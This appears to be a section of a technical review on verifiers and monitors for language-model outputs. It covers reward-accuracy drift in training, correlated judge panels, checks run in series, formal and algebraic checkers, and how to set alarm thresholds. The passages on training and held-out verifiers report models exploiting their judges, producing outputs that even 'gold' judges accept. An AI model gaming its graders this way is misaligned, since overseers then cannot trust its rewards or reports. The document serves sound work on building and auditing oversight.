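A verifier can lose accuracy during training even if nobody changes it. Training removes the errors the verifier catches, and the model makes subtler errors as it improves. Verifiers miss such errors more often in strong models' answers. The model may also discover new outputs that the verifier wrongly accepts.

Gupta and Joshi cite direct measurements of rewards becoming less accurate during training. When a model trained on its own majority answers, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the rewards kept rising. When a weak judge graded medical answers, the undeserved share of newly awarded credit grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. For verifiers that compare an answer with a trusted key, this drift is still largely a hypothesis outside experiments with planted errors.

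A verifier's accuracy before training is therefore at best a rough guide to how much it will improve a model. In one comparison, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Another verifier was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker on a fixed test, but produced a model only 0.8 points better.

### Remedies

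If the model's answers have moved away from those the verifier learned from, retraining the verifier on newly labeled answers can show it what it now gets wrong. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining a reward model k times during a run would add βd log(k) to the final score, but they assumed that α and β stay the same each time and didn't run the experiment. Balcan and colleagues prove that, with the same amount of data, a verifier trained only on old records can accept far more wrong steps than one that learns from the answers its own verdicts lead to.

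In the closest measured result, from a study in Gupta and Joshi's review, researchers searched for outputs that a judge wrongly accepted and trained the judge to reject them. Average false acceptances during later training runs fell from 655 to 42, and all eight collapses seen with the original judge disappeared. A new search still found outputs that the improved judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time, so one round of retraining didn't permanently fix the judge.

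A verifier kept out of training can reveal that rewards are rising without real improvement, as the separate programming tests did. It helps most if it judges by different standards from the verifier used in training. In one study, models trained with a strong judge scored well on a list of criteria, but judges without the list preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. In another, an auditing agent blind to the judge flagged all six runs in which the model had exploited the judge.

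A held-out verifier can share the training verifier's blind spots. Gupta and Joshi describe models that were trained against reasoning judges and gave answers that also fooled the "gold" judge used as the standard. Developers who use the held-out verifier to choose which trained model to keep are also selecting against it, so its verdicts become less informative each time.

**Checking against ground truth.** Egashira and colleagues replaced their flawed verifier with a perfect one on some training steps. When they did this on one step in ten, training that would have stalled was only delayed. To prevent collapse, they had to do it on half of the steps. The models usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct work. The flawed verifier then accepted everything, so all the useful learning came from the perfect one.

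Where the true checks are used can matter more than how many there are. In one study, models graded themselves except on 20% of the problems, for which the researchers supplied correct answers. This prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. In another study, repairing the 18 worst sets of programming tests removed about half of the false acceptances.

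## How should monitoring systems combine and use failure predictors?

An operator who can run several checks usually gains more from a new kind of evidence than from extra language-model judges. In one study, a panel of 21 judges carried about as much information as 2.6 independent ones. In another, running a fifth of each task's unit tests distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones more accurately than a panel of seven judges did. Tests, calculators and proof checkers don't miss errors for the same reasons a language model does, but someone still has to choose what they check and may choose wrongly.

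### What another judge adds

If n judges assess the same answers and their errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about this many independent judges:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

Averaging n independent errors divides their variance by n, but averaging correlated errors reduces it less. If each pair of errors has correlation r, averaging n of them reduces the variance as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent errors. For 21 judges with a correlation of 0.36, that is 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36), or 2.6. Doubling the panel to 42 judges raises this number only to 2.7, and no number of judges can raise it above 1/r, or 2.8.

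*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured these correlations for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On MNLI and SNLI, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose the more likely explanation for a pair of events. A hundred people labelled each item in these three tests, and the majority label counted as correct. On RewardBench, the models chose the better of two AI responses.

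| Test | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The table favours the best judge because that judge was selected using the same labels used to score it. Still, its 6.5-point lead on SNLI is too large for lucky selection to explain. An operator could use a few hundred labelled cases to find a good judge, then pay for one model instead of nine.

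Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the number of effective votes on MNLI from 2.18 to 1.93. Some of the drop came from having two fewer judges, but the best judges also tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised their average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

Unanimous verdicts were much less reliable than they looked. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't share, but even on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes.

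Larger panels do no better. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026), 32 judges gave 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes on the same three language tests. Li, Yu and Li also raised the accuracy of panels of five or seven judges by 0.1 to 1.1 points by replacing at most two members. The models they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. The top models made largely the same errors, so a weaker model with different errors added more. Finding such a swap requires labelled cases, as does finding the best single judge.

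Panels that rate answers on a scale have the same problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the median rating of several judges was not reliably better than the most accurate judge's rating on any of seven tasks.

### A panel that beat its members

The panel worth 2.6 votes was still more accurate than any of its judges. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models, each with three different prompts, to check product details for an online shop. If a listing for a laptop stand mentions a "Silver Finish", a judge should mark the colour silver as correct, the colour black as incorrect, and a weight of 1.2 kg as unknown. The majority vote was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

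Using different models helped more than using different prompts. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, and one model with three prompts was right 89.9% of the time. Errors were less correlated between models (0.34) than between prompts for the same model (0.53).

The panel also helped decide which answers were correct. Another program had generated the 12,726 cases and their labels, and an expert reviewed a label only if the panel disagreed with it. In the other 88.9% of cases, the panel agreed with the label, which then counted as correct, so the panel couldn't be marked wrong.

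An expert later audited 400 of the agreed cases and overturned 12 of the labels. After weighting, this implies that about 2.4% of the agreed labels are wrong. Correcting them would lower the panel's accuracy by about 2 points. It would also change the best judge's score, because that judge was marked wrong whenever it correctly disagreed with a wrong label. But the judge would have to have been right on about three quarters of the wrongly labelled cases to erase the panel's lead, so some of the lead is probably real.

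The two panels had similar numbers of effective votes but compared quite differently with their best members. This is possible because pairwise correlations don't determine how often a majority is wrong. An example from Chen has three judges who are each wrong half the time, and any two of them are both wrong a quarter of the time. Their errors are uncorrelated, so the formula gives three effective votes. But there are at least two ways this could happen:

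| Pattern of errors | Majority wrong |
|---|---|
| Exactly two judges are wrong on 75% of cases, and none on the rest | 75% |
| Exactly one judge is wrong on 75% of cases, and all three on the rest | 25% |

A low number of effective votes is a good reason not to add more judges of the same kind to a panel. To find out whether the panel works well, an operator has to test the whole panel on labelled cases.

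### Checks in series

An operator can require every check to accept an answer before releasing it, instead of taking a vote. In practice, early checks remove the easy errors, so later checks catch a smaller share of the remaining errors than they would if the checks erred independently.

Suppose a base model gives 100 wrong answers, of which 80 are easy to detect and 20 are hard. Each check has a 10% chance of accepting an easy error and a 90% chance of accepting a hard one. On average, the first check lets through 8 easy errors and 18 hard ones, so it catches 74%. A second check with the same acceptance rates catches only 35% of the errors that reach it, and a third catches 14%.

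Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the general case. Let α be the chance that a check accepts a particular wrong answer, and let p be the share of the base model's answers that are right. If the checks accept every right answer, then after k checks

share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) E[αᵏ])

where E is the average over all wrong answers. For an error with α = 0.1, αᵏ almost vanishes after a few checks, but for an error with α = 1 it never shrinks at all. If 10% of wrong answers always pass, E[αᵏ] can't fall below 0.1. A base model that is right half the time then can't get above 91%, however many checks the operator adds.

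The table shows Han's results when the base model is right half the time and each check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average. The correlated columns assume a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same wrong answer. In the last column, the checks also reject a third of right answers on average.

| Checks | Right, if checks are independent | Right, if correlated | Right, if correlated and some right answers fail |
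|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 75.1% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 75.1% |

An operator who assumed the checks were independent would expect ten of them to leave about six wrong answers per million, but the true figure is about 18,000. In the last column, accuracy peaks at five checks and falls to 62% after twenty, because right answers that almost always pass are rarer in this example than wrong answers that almost always pass. Even the first five checks reject about 82% of the right answers.

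These parameters are invented, and Han tested the method only on simulated data. But an operator can measure the correlation for a real verifier by running it twice on each of a few hundred known errors. If it accepts a share a of them each time and a share b both times, the correlation is

(b − a²) / (a(1 − a))

With a = 0.30 and b = 0.153, this gives 0.3. The ceiling is much harder to measure. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per error were too few to distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, but fifty were enough.

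The known errors must come from the base model that the verifier will check. Tsui found that planted errors are often easier to catch than real ones. Errors saved from an older model may also include fewer of those that the verifier always accepts. A fair test of a second check likewise uses the errors that the first check accepted, since those are the only errors that will reach it.

### Checks that don't learn

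Running a test can settle a question that judges get wrong by reasoning. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) describes a program that counts the n-digit numbers starting or ending with 1. The program used a correct formula, 18 × 10ⁿ⁻² for n above 1, and passed the tests, but a panel of seven language models rejected it by four votes to three. One of the judges had made a mistake in its own derivation.

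Shu compared the same panel with tests on 3,241 programs by other models, running the first fifth of each task's test suite:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Panel alone | 82.4% |
| Panel, with the test result replacing one majority vote when the split is 4–3 | 85.6% |
| Tests alone | 87.6% |

Giving the tests a single vote wasted much of their value. One vote can change the outcome only when the panel splits 4–3, which happened for 16% of the programs. Of the panel's 569 errors, 370 came with larger majorities, so one vote could not have corrected them. Replacing a judge with the tests also left the number of effective votes almost unchanged, so an operator who relied on that number would have concluded that the tests added nothing.

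The comparison favours the tests. A program counted as correct if it passed the full test suite, which included the tests used for checking, so a correct program could never fail the check. Several of the judges were also small models, such as GPT-4o mini. Still, if failing a test is near-certain proof of a fault, it makes more sense to reject the program outright and use language-model judges to look for faults in the programs that pass. *JuryProbe* (2026) similarly sends a factual claim to be checked against evidence when a panel accepts it but the risk of a shared error is high.

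Fast checks can also run while the base model is still working. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a method that picks out equations as a model writes its solution and tests each one with a computer algebra system in about 25 milliseconds. If the two sides of an equation don't match, the method deletes anything written after the faulty line, adds a note that the line is wrong, and lets the model continue. On 2,700 symbolic maths problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B from 62.4% to 68.0% and that of Gemma-4-12B from 45.2% to 48.2%. Each answer took 6% to 7% more tokens.

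The weakest model, Qwen3-4B, gained only 1.4 points. The checker flagged about a fifth of its answers, compared with half of Qwen3-30B's, although the smaller model made far more mistakes. An algebra system can confirm that a line of working is a true identity, but it can't detect a misread problem, a hopeless method or a false premise. It also has to skip equations to be solved, like x² + 2x + 1 = 0, because they aren't identities and would look like errors.

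Some checks can avoid the ceiling on checks in series by using fresh randomness. To check a claimed matrix product AB = C, a program can pick a random vector x of zeros and ones and compare A(Bx) with Cx. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, whatever the error is. No wrong answer can therefore have an α above 0.5, and ten rounds, each with a new x, will all miss the error less than once in a thousand times. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies this idea to people who question a language model's claims.

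A person can limit the risk of accepting a false claim if every check has a known minimum chance of exposing it. That chance may be small. If a conference timetable has 200 requirements and a single clash, checking one requirement at random may have only a 0.5% chance of finding the clash. People also make mistakes. If a reviewer does each check correctly 98% of the time, a true claim passes ten checks only 82% of the time.

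### Checking the right statement

Checks that don't learn can be extremely reliable about a narrow question, and each leaves something open:

| Check | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Executed tests | The program works on the tested inputs | Its behaviour on other inputs |
| Calculator or algebra system | The equation holds | The choice of equation |
| Contradiction check | The answers fit together | All of them, if the errors are consistent |
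| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The translation of the question into that statement |

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) distinguishes between checking that every proposed answer is correct and checking that none is missing. In one maths problem, the correct values of a parameter were 0 and 2, but the model proposed only 2. Substituting 2 into the problem confirmed that value but could not reveal that 0 was missing. Solving the equation separately and comparing the full set of solutions with the model's answer revealed the omission.

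Yin also asks where the standard for a check comes from. In the Safe system, the proof checker Lean verifies each step of a model's reasoning, but a language model writes the formal statements that Lean checks. If a question is about all whole numbers and the formal statement covers only positive ones, Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. A person can read a short formal statement more easily than a long proof, so checking the statements is a good use of review time.

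A system with an accurate checker can perform worse than the language model alone, as Yin's maths system did. It split problems into parts and verified them with a checker that had passed all 42 of its unit tests. On 20 problems, the language model alone got every answer right in all three runs, while the full system got 16, 15 and 13 right. Yin attributes the losses mainly to how the language model divided the problems, which sometimes gave the checker the wrong questions. The test was small and too easy for the model, so it provides little evidence about how often checking helps.

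### A simple checker that may be perfect

Two complex systems tend to fail on the same hard cases, so an engineer can't multiply their failure rates. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case where multiplying is allowed. If one of the systems is so simple that it might contain no faults at all, then

failure rate of the pair ≤ p_A × p_B

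Here p_A is the probability that the complex system fails on a random case, and p_B is the probability that the simple checker has any relevant fault. Whether the checker has a fault doesn't depend on how hard the case is, so learning that the complex system has just failed doesn't change p_B. The bound is also cautious, because it assumes that a faulty checker misses every failure.

One example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail in at most one in 1,000 emergencies. A much simpler hard-wired system could also shut down the reactor. If assessors were 99% confident that the simple system had no design faults, the pair would fail in at most one in 100,000 emergencies.

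This argument gives no reason to trust a learned verifier, because nobody can plausibly claim that it never misses an error. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the argument to "quasi-perfect" checkers in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, but a large neural network is far from quasi-perfect too.

Simple rules can qualify. For the ticket to the wedding in York, a few lines of code can compare the train's arrival time with the deadline. If the agent picks a late train 2% of the time and you are 99% sure that the code is sound, the chance that a late booking goes through is at most 0.02%. This bound averages over two possibilities. Either the code is sound and stops every late booking, or it is faulty and may stop none.

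That leaves mistakes that affect both the agent and the checker. If the agent misreads the invitation and gives the code the wrong deadline in 0.5% of cases, up to 0.5% of bookings could be late despite the check, 25 times the original bound. Littlewood and Rushby add a term for such shared causes:

failure rate of the pair ≤ C + p_A × p_B

The suggested cautious value of C for a reactor is 1 in 100,000, which is as large as the whole product in the Sizewell example. In the train example, asking the user to confirm the deadline would help more than testing the code further.

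A monitor can also cause harm while working exactly as specified. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby weigh the harm from missed failures against the harm from false alarms. The false alarm on this flight was very harmful because it triggered a reset, and a warning light would have been much less disruptive.

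### Setting up a monitor

The designer should first decide what an alarm will do. Sending an answer to a reviewer takes a few minutes, so a high false alarm rate may be acceptable. Blocking a payment needs stronger evidence, and stopping an agent's run is worthwhile only if the savings outweigh the resources the monitor uses and the loss of runs that would have succeeded. The designer should also decide what happens to cases that a check can't handle. One of Yin's systems records these as "skip", separately from passes, so nobody mistakes an unchecked answer for a good one.

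The threshold then depends on how often the base model fails and how many alarms people can review. Suppose a service produces 10,000 answers a day, 2% of them wrong, and reviewers have time for 300 alarms.

| Threshold | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Alarms per day | Errors flagged | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 0.5% | 129 | 80 | 120 |
| Middle | 60% | 1.8% | 296 | 120 | 80 |
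| Loose | 80% | 6% | 748 | 160 | 40 |

The middle threshold suits this team. With the loose threshold, reviewers who read 300 of the 748 alarms at random would find only about 64 errors, fewer than with the strict one. Sorting the queue by risk avoids this problem, because reviewers start with the riskiest cases and stop when they run out of time.

The table also shows whether adding reviewers would save more than it costs. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one raises 452 more alarms and catches 40 more real errors. At Chow's example prices of $1 per check and $50 per unnoticed error, the extra reviews cost $452 and save $2,000.

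Before launch, someone should send known failures through the whole system to check that its parts are connected. Yin found that one fact-checking setting in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to language models, did nothing unless the user also enabled a separate component. With that component off, all 30 contradictory answers passed, and the user got no warning.

After launch, reviewers see the false alarms but not the missed failures, so they also need to audit a random sample of unflagged answers. At the middle threshold, about 0.8% of unflagged answers are wrong, so auditing 50 a day for 30 days would turn up about 12 errors in 1,500 answers. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate would then run from 0.4% to 1.4%. The catch rate could therefore be anywhere from 47% to 75%, which is imprecise but enough to distinguish a working monitor from a useless one.

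If reviewers find no errors in n random cases, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Scarinci and colleagues found no errors in 100 cases where all 21 judges agreed, and they used an error rate of zero for that group when estimating the quality of their dataset. An error rate of up to 3% would also be consistent with that result.

Any change of base model, verifier or prompt calls for a new calibration, as does training the base model against the verifier. If the base model's error rate drops from 2% to 0.5% and the monitor's catch and false alarm rates stay the same, the share of alarms that are real falls from 41% to 14%. The stated risks become too high as well. Bayes' rule can correct them:

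new odds of failure = old odds × (new base rate odds / old base rate odds)

An answer with a stated risk of 20% under the old model has a corrected risk of about 6% under the new one. This correction assumes that the new model makes the same kinds of errors, only less often. A stronger model's errors are usually harder to catch, so the operator also needs to grade a fresh sample of its answers. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, about 700 graded answers were enough to fix most of the miscalibration on a new dataset. But at an error rate of 0.5%, 700 random answers would contain only three or four errors, far too few to measure a catch rate. The operator would have to grade many more, or keep the old model running on the riskiest work until the audits have found enough of the new model's mistakes.
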